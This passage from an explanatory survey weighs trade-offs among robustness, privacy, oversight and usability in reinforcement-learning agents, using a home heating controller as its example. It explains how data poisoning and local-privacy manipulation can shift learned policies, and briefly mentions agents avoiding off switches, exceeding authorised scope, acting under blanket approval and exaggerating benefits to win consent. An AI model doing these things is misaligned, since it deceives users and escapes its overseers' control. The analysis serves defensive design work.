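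Experiments with the game Overcooked provide some of the missing evidence. Carroll and colleagues built two simulated people from separate recordings, one for training and one for testing, so the test partner was new to the agent. The agent's advantage over other agents was still larger with the simulated person than with real people. The researchers suspect that this is because people learned to work around the other agents' habits, for example by keeping out of their way, while the simulated person did not learn. A planning agent that relied on a model of its partner did well when the model was exact, but got stuck in loops when paired with the other simulated person.

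A later method, *BCR-DRL* (2024), uses simulated people based on Carroll and colleagues' recordings, along with an artificial partner that behaves more randomly. This partner makes the test harder, but its random behaviour is different from that of a person who changes her mind because of something the agent did.

Simulated users can still help researchers choose which agents to test with people. Strouse and colleagues used them this way, and the agent that did best in simulation also did best with the participants. But simulations cannot measure how satisfied real people would be. In the Hanabi experiments, even the scores that real people achieved did little to predict their ratings.

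### Do explanations help people or only reassure them?

People might use an unpredictable agent more successfully if it came with explanations. *Implementation of Human-AI Interaction in Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence for and against this. In one controlled study, experts who used a decision aid with visual explanations, such as heatmaps, had success rates about 5% to 8% higher than experts who used it without explanations. In another, people relied too much on advice simply because it was labelled "AI-generated", even when it contradicted their own correct judgement.

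An explanation that makes people follow an agent more often can look like a success whether or not it helps them to judge the advice. Suppose a heating controller's advice is right 80% of the time, and a resident accepts 70% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice. She decides correctly in

$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 70\%$$

of cases. Now the controller adds a fluent explanation to everything, and she accepts 90% of its advice, right or wrong. She decides correctly in $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 74\%$ of cases.

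Her performance has improved, but she can no longer tell good advice from bad. When the advice is wrong, she now notices only 10% of the time, down from 70%. She would be right more often, 80% of the time, if she always followed the controller. If a fault later reduced the controller's accuracy to 50%, she would decide correctly only half the time with the explanations, compared with 70% without them. A study should therefore measure people's confidence and report separately how they respond to right and wrong advice.

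The heatmap result suggests that some explanations do improve performance. But it is weak evidence about reinforcement-learning agents, because judging a single recommendation differs from working with a partner that acts continuously. In Hanabi or Overcooked, people need to know what the agent will do next, and they may not be able to predict that from a list of the inputs that influenced its last move.

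*On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) studies a display that shows an agent's predicted next few moves in Overcooked as a trail of arrows. A separate model makes the predictions. A researcher can check whether such a display helps by comparing how many soups teams serve with and without it.

Another approach is to explain only when necessary. According to Xiao and colleagues, Okamura and Yamada built a system that monitored how much people relied on it and alerted them when they seemed to trust it too much or too little. This helped people adjust their trust to the system's actual performance. But the system needs a good estimate of its own reliability, or its alerts will mislead people.

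### Usability for the people who build agents

Developers are users too, and an agent that only its inventors can train will not reach many households. In *"It's Unwieldy and It Takes a Lot of Time"*, Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann (2020) interviewed people who create agents for commercial games at large studios, independent studios and industrial research laboratories. They found difficulties at every stage, from designing an agent to implementing and evaluating it. The Microsoft experiment illustrates one of these difficulties, because every new weight required hours of retraining.

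The methods that make agents better partners add to this burden. Strouse and colleagues had to choose their pool of training partners by hand, and they warn that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large pool. Gao and colleagues retrained an existing agent for 52 hours on 288 graphics processors and 49,600 processor cores. A small studio could not afford to repeat that every time players want something different.

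Much of the work goes into choosing hyperparameters, the settings that a developer fixes before training, such as the learning rate or the weight $\alpha$. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a way to measure how much an algorithm depends on them. They compare its average performance when the developer tunes it separately for every environment with its best average performance under a single setting for all environments:

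$$\text{Sensitivity} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E} \max_h \, p(e,h) \;-\; \max_h \, \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E} p(e,h)$$

$E$ is the set of environments, and $p(e,h)$ is the performance in environment $e$ with settings $h$, on a scale that makes environments comparable.

Suppose a heating algorithm has two settings. The first scores 0.9 in old houses and 0.5 in new ones, and the second scores 0.4 and 0.8. If each kind of house gets its best setting, the average is $(0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85$. The best single setting is the first, which averages 0.7, so the sensitivity is $0.85 - 0.7 = 0.15$. Another algorithm that scores 0.75 in both kinds of house with one setting would look worse in a paper that tuned separately for each kind, but it would be the better choice for an installer with ten thousand houses who doesn't have time to tune each one.

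Adkins and colleagues applied their method to variants of PPO, the training method that Cullen and colleagues used for their shutdownable agents. The results suggest that some apparent performance improvements may come from greater reliance on tuning.

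## Do these goals conflict, and how can a designer choose among them?

Every goal a developer adds to an agent brings more settings to tune, and a setting that helps with one goal may interfere with another. For example, a heating controller that ignores odd sensor readings may also ignore a resident who turns the dial at an odd hour. Researchers have proved some of these relations between goals and measured others in small studies, but they have only arguments for several more.

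### When a push is not a disturbance

Pinto and colleagues trained walking robots against an adversary that pushed on their bodies until they learned to stay on course. A person who wants to move such a robot out of her way also pushes on it. The robot would presumably resist her too, although the experiment did not test this.

Robot arms can have the same problem without any learning. Most use impedance control, which makes the arm behave as if a spring tied it to its planned path. A person can push the arm aside, but it returns to the path when she lets go. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, a journal article that includes parts of a 2017 paper by Bajcsy and others, instead treat the push as information about what the person wants. They write her reward as

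$$r = \theta \cdot \phi(x, u_r, u_h) - \lambda \lVert u_h \rVert^2$$

where $\phi$ lists features of the situation $x$, such as the height of a cup above the table, and $\theta$ gives the weight she puts on each. The robot's action is $u_r$ and hers is $u_h$. The last term means that she would rather not push at all, so a push suggests that the robot has the wrong weights.

Working out the best response exactly would take too long while the arm is moving. The robot therefore compares the path it planned, $\xi_r$, with the path that the push implies, $\xi_h$, and adjusts its estimate of the weights. In simplified form, the update is

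$$\hat\theta \leftarrow \hat\theta + \alpha\left[\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)\right]$$

where $\Phi$ adds up the features along a path and $\alpha$ is a learning rate. Suppose the planned path scores 0.8 for height and the pushed path 0.5. With $\alpha = 1$, the weight on height falls by 0.3, so the robot keeps the cup lower for the rest of the task, even after the person lets go.

Ten people tested this on a real arm that began each task with a wrong objective, such as carrying a cup over a laptop. They used significantly less force and time with the learning arm than with impedance control, and the arm came closer to the desired behaviour. On a seven-point scale, their rating of how well the robot understood them rose from 1.7 to 5.1, but they did not find the learning arm more predictable. One participant said that after a hard push it sometimes "would seem to fall into another mode".

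The researchers had shown participants the desired path beforehand, so nearly every push was deliberate. In a home, a child might bump into the arm, and an arm that learned from every contact would learn from the bump too. Even a deliberate push can be partly accidental, because someone pressing a cup towards the table may also tilt it.

A second study, with 12 people, compared an arm that updated all its weights after each push with one that updated only the weight of the feature that had changed most. Updating one weight at a time caused fewer changes in the wrong direction. It also brought the arm closer to the intended objective when both height and angle needed correcting. When only the height was wrong, it gave a better result for the angle but a worse one for the height.

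These studies measure a conflict that a designer can reduce but not remove. The more readily a robot learns from contact, the more it can learn from accidental contact. A stop button avoids some of the ambiguity, since people seldom press one by accident, but they cannot use it to tell the robot to carry the cup lower.

### Poisoned data and privacy noise

Privacy and robustness can support each other. Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the result of training, even if that person supplies false data on purpose.

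Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) proved in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* how much protection this gives. Changing one record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so an attacker who changes $k$ records can multiply it by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$. The table shows the limits when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and an outcome, such as a policy that leaves the boiler off in a frost, had a 1% probability with honest data.

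| Altered records | Largest possible factor | Largest possible probability of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.1% |
| 5 | 1.65 | 1.65% |
| 20 | 7.4 | 7.4% |
| 50 | 148 | 100% |

The guarantee is useful against five false records but not against fifty. It depends on the number of altered records, not their share of the data, so a company with a million households gets the same bound as one with a thousand if both use the same $\varepsilon$. But the larger company can use a smaller $\varepsilon$, because the noise matters less in a larger total.

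Ma, Zhu and Hsu also attacked private learners, though these were simple statistical models, not reinforcement-learning agents. In one test with $\varepsilon = 1$, they altered 100 of 1,598 wine records and raised the predicted quality of a poor wine. Their attacks always achieved less than the bound allows. The true protection may therefore be better than the bound guarantees, or a cleverer attacker might do more damage.

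For agents that learn from a fixed set of past data, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, turn the same idea into a guarantee about return. They add noise during training and prove that

$$J(\tilde\pi) \ge e^{-\varepsilon}\left(J(\pi) - b\delta\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy trained on clean data, $\tilde\pi$ is the one trained on poisoned data, and $b$ is the highest possible return. Here $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ cover all the altered records together. In their experiments, the guarantee limited the loss to half the return with up to 7% of the data poisoned. The earlier method they compare themselves with managed this for only 0.008%.

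The guarantee compares two policies that both learned with noise. Suppose ordinary training would give a return of 100 and the noise lowers it to 70. A guarantee of half the return then means 35, not 50. A designer who expects no poisoning loses 30 units of return for no benefit, unless the household also wants the privacy.

Privacy and robustness can even use the same mechanism. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *On Private and Robust Bandits*, study an agent that repeatedly picks one of $K$ actions and sees a reward that may be false. Their algorithm counts any reported reward beyond a set threshold as zero. This stops a false report of a million from dominating the average, and it also limits each person's influence, so the agent needs less noise to protect her. If very large rewards are rare, every algorithm has a regret on some problem of at least about

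$$\sqrt{KT} + \frac{K}{\varepsilon} + \alpha T$$

where $T$ is the number of decisions, $\alpha$ is the share of false rewards, and constants are left out. With four actions, 10,000 decisions, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 and 1% false rewards, the terms are 200, 40 and 100. After a million decisions they are 2,000, 40 and 10,000. The losses from privacy and false data simply add up, and Wu and colleagues show that their algorithm nearly reaches this limit.

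All of this assumes that a trusted company adds the noise. Under local privacy, where each household adds its own, the relation reverses. *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) explains that each household's message contains very little information, so the company has to magnify it, which also magnifies false messages.

Suppose 10,000 devices report whether anyone is at home, as $+1$ or $-1$, and each sends the correct value with a probability of 55% (an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.2). The average message is a tenth of the true average, so the company multiplies it by ten. If an attacker controls 100 devices and switches their messages from $-1$ to $+1$, the estimated share of occupied homes rises by 10 percentage points. If the same 100 households lied about being at home but their devices added the noise as designed, the estimate would rise by only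 one point.

An attacker needs a smaller share of the devices when there are more possible answers. With $d$ answers, controlling a share of about $\varepsilon/\sqrt{d}$ is enough to make the results useless. For 100 answers and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, this is about 1% of the devices. Cheu and colleagues prove their results for systems in which each user sends a single message, with no back-and-forth. A reinforcement-learning agent keeps sending out new policies and collecting new data, so the proof does not cover it directly.

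Learning from people's preferences seems to have the same weakness. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) finds a similar magnification when someone corrupts the preference labels after the privacy noise has been added. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) also distinguishes corruption before the noise from corruption after it.

A household that does not trust the company with its data therefore makes it easier for other people to corrupt the shared policy. Cheu and colleagues recommend checking that devices run the proper software, or using cryptography to get the accuracy of centrally added noise without having to trust the company.

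### Oversight needs records

To check whether a controller has learned to avoid its off switch, an overseer needs to know when residents used the dial and what the controller did before and afterwards. From the same log, the overseer would also learn that somebody was up at three in the morning with a fever. We can infer a conflict between controllability and privacy from what each requires, but its size depends on how much detail the overseer needs.

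Adding noise solves the problem for some kinds of oversight. If the company wants to know how many of 10,000 households had a command ignored last week, it can add noise with a standard deviation of 14 to the count it publishes and still notice if something went wrong in 500 homes. But the lodger needs to know whether the controller ignored her, and the same noise would make that impossible to tell, so her case requires an exact record.

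A device could keep the detailed log in the house for the residents and send the company only totals with random noise added. Investigating a fault would then take longer, because an engineer would need a resident's permission, and the residents could still see each other's night-time activity in the log.

Steering an agent also creates private information. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Aligning Personalized Conversational Recommendation Agents with Users' Privacy Preferences*, point out that a model of what somebody wants to keep secret is itself sensitive. If a resident lets the controller share every room's temperature except the back bedroom's, her settings reveal that she wants to keep something about that room private. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest keeping such a model on the user's own device.

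Explanations can also compromise privacy. In one of their examples, an agent explains that it recommended a health app because of the user's recent searches for diabetes products, which reveals what it has inferred about her. A controller that displayed "heating the back bedroom because someone is awake" would help the resident who wondered about the gas bill, but it would also show her visitors that someone was awake in that room. A vaguer message would protect her privacy better but explain less.

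### How many decisions can a person make?

People can protect their privacy and keep control by approving each of an agent's actions, but this uses up the time the agent was supposed to save. *PrivWeb* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in web agents, which use websites on a person's behalf and can read whatever is on the screen.

The researchers first interviewed 15 users of such agents. Participants wanted control at sensitive moments, such as payments and screenshots, but did not want to supervise every step. Many did not know what data the agents collected.

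The team then built PrivWeb, an add-on that uses a language model on the user's computer to find private information on a page and hide it from the agent. PrivWeb pauses the agent and asks the user to allow or deny access to financial details, identity numbers, online accounts and email addresses. Other information, such as names and health details, stays hidden by default, and a side panel lists it without interrupting the task.

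Fourteen people tried PrivWeb and two alternatives, one that showed them the private information but gave them no control and one with neither feature. They rated PrivWeb significantly better than either alternative at protecting personal information, and 13 of the 14 preferred it for their own use. People found it frustrating to see the information without being able to act on it, and one participant said of that version, "It's almost better not to tell me anything at all."

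Participants also complained about having to make frequent decisions. One said that if he had to supervise the agent constantly, "I might as well do it myself." Ratings for mental demand and effort did not differ significantly between the versions, so PrivWeb may have struck a good balance. With only 14 participants, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate increase in effort. Perceived control ($p = 0.06$) and overall user experience ($p = 0.10$) also did not differ significantly, despite participants' clear preference.

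The balance depends on how well the software detects sensitive information. In a separate test, PrivWeb's language model classified 75.4% of private items correctly, but only 71.1% of online identities and 72.5% of identity numbers. PrivWeb is supposed to stop and ask the user about both. Users could correct a mistake by clicking on the item, but seldom did. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that users found constant checking too much work and assumed the agent needed the data.

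A designer can use the off-switch game to work out when a request for approval is worth making. Suppose the controller proposes acts worth 10 if they are good and $-10$ if they are bad, and 95% of them are good. Acting without asking is worth 9 on average. If a resident reads every request and makes the wrong choice 2% of the time, asking is worth 9.3, a gain of 0.3 before we subtract anything for her time. If she has stopped reading and approves everything, asking is worth 9 again, because her answers no longer protect her from bad acts.

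When only 60% of the acts are good, as in the earlier example of the empty house, asking gains 3.8. A designer should therefore have the agent ask only when an act is uncertain or could do a lot of harm, as PrivWeb does with bank details. Matt Robb's "always allow" setting for the agent that sold his keyboard instead removed both the routine requests and the one that mattered.

Usability can also conflict with hiding a robot's goal. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) calls a robot's motion legible if it lets an observer infer the goal quickly and confidently. A robot reaching for the left of two cups might swing out to the left to make its choice obvious. The household robot that hides whether it is fetching laundry or medicine has to avoid movements that reveal its goal.

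For a single observer, these aims are opposites by definition. They can coexist if the resident has information that the visitor lacks. For example, the robot could message her phone and then take the ambiguous route. This helps only if she carries her phone, and a robot whose destination the visitor cannot guess may still unnerve him.

Robustness, by contrast, can make an agent easier to use, as it did for the people who cooked with Strouse and colleagues' agent. But a controller that coped with faults by changing its timetable every few days might be harder to use, because residents could never learn what to expect.

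### Choosing between designs

Suppose an engineer has tested five heating controllers, with these made-up results:

| Design | Return on normal days | Return when the sensor often fails | Emergency commands ignored | Epsilon for the winter | Residents who can change the schedule unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 100 | 60 | 0% | No guarantee | 90% |
| F | 92 | 80 | 0% | 1 | 85% |
| G | 88 | 82 | 0% | 0.1 | 60% |
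| H | 86 | 78 | 0% | 1 | 80% |
| I | 95 | 85 | 0.5% | 1 | 90% |

The engineer can begin by ruling out controllers that break a fixed limit. If the controller must obey every emergency command, this excludes controller I, however good its other results are. If $\varepsilon$ may not exceed 1, it also excludes E. The engineer can drop H as well, because F is at least as good on every measure and better on three. This leaves F and G. G protects privacy much better and performs slightly better when the sensor fails, but 40% of residents cannot change its schedule without help.

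The engineer could use a weighted sum to pick one of them, but would have to decide how many units of return a reduction in $\varepsilon$ from 1 to 0.1 is worth, and few residents could say whether the answer was reasonable. Finding out who the 40% are would be more informative. If they are mostly older people living alone, G would protect their data but leave them unable to run their own heating.

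Limits suit harms that people do not want to trade for anything else. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This may be an example of a limit, since OpenAI evidently treated staying within scope as a condition for release. With a weighted sum, enough extra capability could have made up for the model's failure to do so.

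The case shows that a developer may give up a more capable product for control, at least for a time. Other designers can copy little from it, because "not reliably" is not a number and the decision became public through press reports. A company may also delay a release for commercial or legal reasons, so the decision does not show how much OpenAI would give up for control in general.

A designer can also let users set the balance. This works best for trade-offs that an agent can adjust while it runs, such as how much comfort to give up to save gas. Residents cannot adjust the privacy of a finished policy this way, because training fixes its $\varepsilon$. They can only decide what data their device sends from now on.

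Zhang, Li and colleagues propose that an agent work with each user to learn her privacy preferences. They build on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the off-switch game. The agent describes the situation using the five elements of contextual integrity and represents the user's preference as a hidden reward, $R_{\text{user}}(C, a)$, for taking action $a$ in context $C$. It explains what data it would use and why, observes her answer, and updates its belief by Bayes' rule. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward.

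Suppose a controller could use a resident's phone location to warm the house before she arrives. It assigns a 30% probability to her being very private, in which case using her location is worth $-3$ to her, and a 70% probability to her being relaxed about it, in which case it is worth 2. The expected value is 0.5, so the controller would use her location. But it asks first, and she refuses. If a very private person refuses 90% of the time and a relaxed one 20%, the probability that she is very private rises to about 66%, and the expected value falls to about $-1.3$. The controller stops using her location and does not ask again unless the situation is new or the stakes are high.

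This would save her many decisions, but the position paper proposing it reports no experiments. The controller's model of her may also be wrong. If she refused because location tracking drains her phone's battery, the controller would hide things she was happy to share. Zhang, Li and colleagues themselves warn that an agent rewarded for obtaining consent could learn to exaggerate the benefits of sharing data. They suggest rewarding it for describing the data use accurately, whatever the user decides.

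The balance a user chooses can also harm someone else. If the resident lets the controller share the hall sensor's data in return for a lower bill, she reveals the lodger's movements as well as her own.

### Who pays for each protection?

The results for F and G are averages over households, so they don't show who loses. Each protection places its costs on particular people:

| Protection | Who benefits most | Who gives something up |
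|---|---|---|
| Heating schedule that allows for sensor faults | Households with a faulty sensor | Households with a good sensor, through higher gas bills |
| Privacy noise added in training | People whose data would identify them | Households with rare habits, through worse service |
| Override that always works | The person at the dial | Anyone else who wanted a different temperature |
| Frequent requests for approval | People whom a wrong act would harm | The user, in time and attention |

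*Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) describes how ordinary technical choices can shift burdens in this way. A designer of a self-driving car might simplify the problem by pointing its sensors only at the road surface. Pedestrians then have to take more care to avoid the car, although nobody consulted them. How far ahead an agent plans has similar effects, because burdens that fall outside this period are not counted.

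They also use a thermostat to explain why testing before release may not reveal such drawbacks. The thermostat reacts to the temperature, which they call control feedback. A learning thermostat also changes its policy based on past data, which is behavioural feedback. Finally, the household adapts to it, for example by wearing different clothes, and this changes the conditions the thermostat learns from. They call this exogenous feedback, and no reward function written beforehand can include all of it.

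In the heating example, the nurse who works changing shifts might buy an electric heater because privacy noise has made her controller unreliable. Her boiler would then use less gas, and the company's figures would show a saving.

### What European law requires

European Union law does not let designers trade away some of these goals. Under Article 14 of the Artificial Intelligence Act, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, and stop it safely with a button or a similar procedure. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on a machine too much. A stop button would therefore be a poor way to meet the article if the system made so many requests that they went unread.

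Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. High-risk systems must perform consistently throughout their lives and withstand errors and faults, including those that arise when they interact with people. Systems that keep learning after release must reduce as far as possible the risk that biased output feeds back into their training. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned data. Articles 14 and 15 together make the robot arm's problem also a legal one, because a system has to withstand people's mistakes and still obey their corrections.

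These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. A controller that only chooses a heating timetable would probably not count as high-risk, but one that served as a safety component of a gas boiler might.

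Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation has applied since 2018, whether or not an AI system is high-risk. An organisation that decides how and why to process personal data must build data protection into its systems from the design stage. By default, it may process only the data necessary for each specific purpose. A heating company could not collect the hall sensor's full log only because it might prove useful later. PrivWeb follows the same principle by hiding information until the user allows access.

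The article requires measures that are appropriate given the state of the art, the cost and the risks to people. It does not prescribe differential privacy or any value of $\varepsilon$. The AI Act similarly requires an "appropriate" level of robustness. The law thus rules out design E if the company has no good reason to collect the data for it, but leaves open the choice between F and G.

Both laws can also apply to a system's logs. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, so that people can trace what went wrong. If those records concern identifiable people, the data protection rules apply to them too. A provider has to decide in advance which events an overseer will need to see, how long to keep the records and who may read them.

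### Writing the choice down

When several designs are lawful and none is best for everyone, people affected by the choice can at least find out how the designer made it. Lambert and colleagues propose a document for this purpose, which they call a Reward Report. It has six sections:

1. System details: who is deploying the system, and where.
2. Optimisation intent: what the system should achieve, and why reinforcement learning is a suitable way to do it.
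3. Institutional interface: how the system may affect different groups of people.
4. Implementation: the technical details, including the reward.
5. Evaluation: how the developers tested the system.
6. Maintenance: how they will monitor it and when they will revise it.

A change-log at the end records later revisions. Lambert and colleagues consider it the most important part, because a one-time description of a system that keeps learning soon goes out of date. They wrote example reports for the film recommender MovieLens, the game-playing program MuZero, and an imagined system that helps self-driving cars merge into traffic.

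A report on the heating controller could state that the company chose F over G because too many residents could not operate G, and that the privacy noise would mean worse service for families with someone ill at home. If the company later raised the weight on saving gas, the change-log would give the date, the reason and the effect on cold mornings. A tenants' association could then object to a particular decision instead of complaining that the heating had got worse.

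The examples show what such reports can contain, but not whether they prevent harm. A company could fill in every section and still leave out the lodger because the designers never thought of her as someone their system affected. The quality of the section on affected groups therefore depends on how thoroughly the company looks for them. A heating company, for example, would need to ask who else lives in the house.
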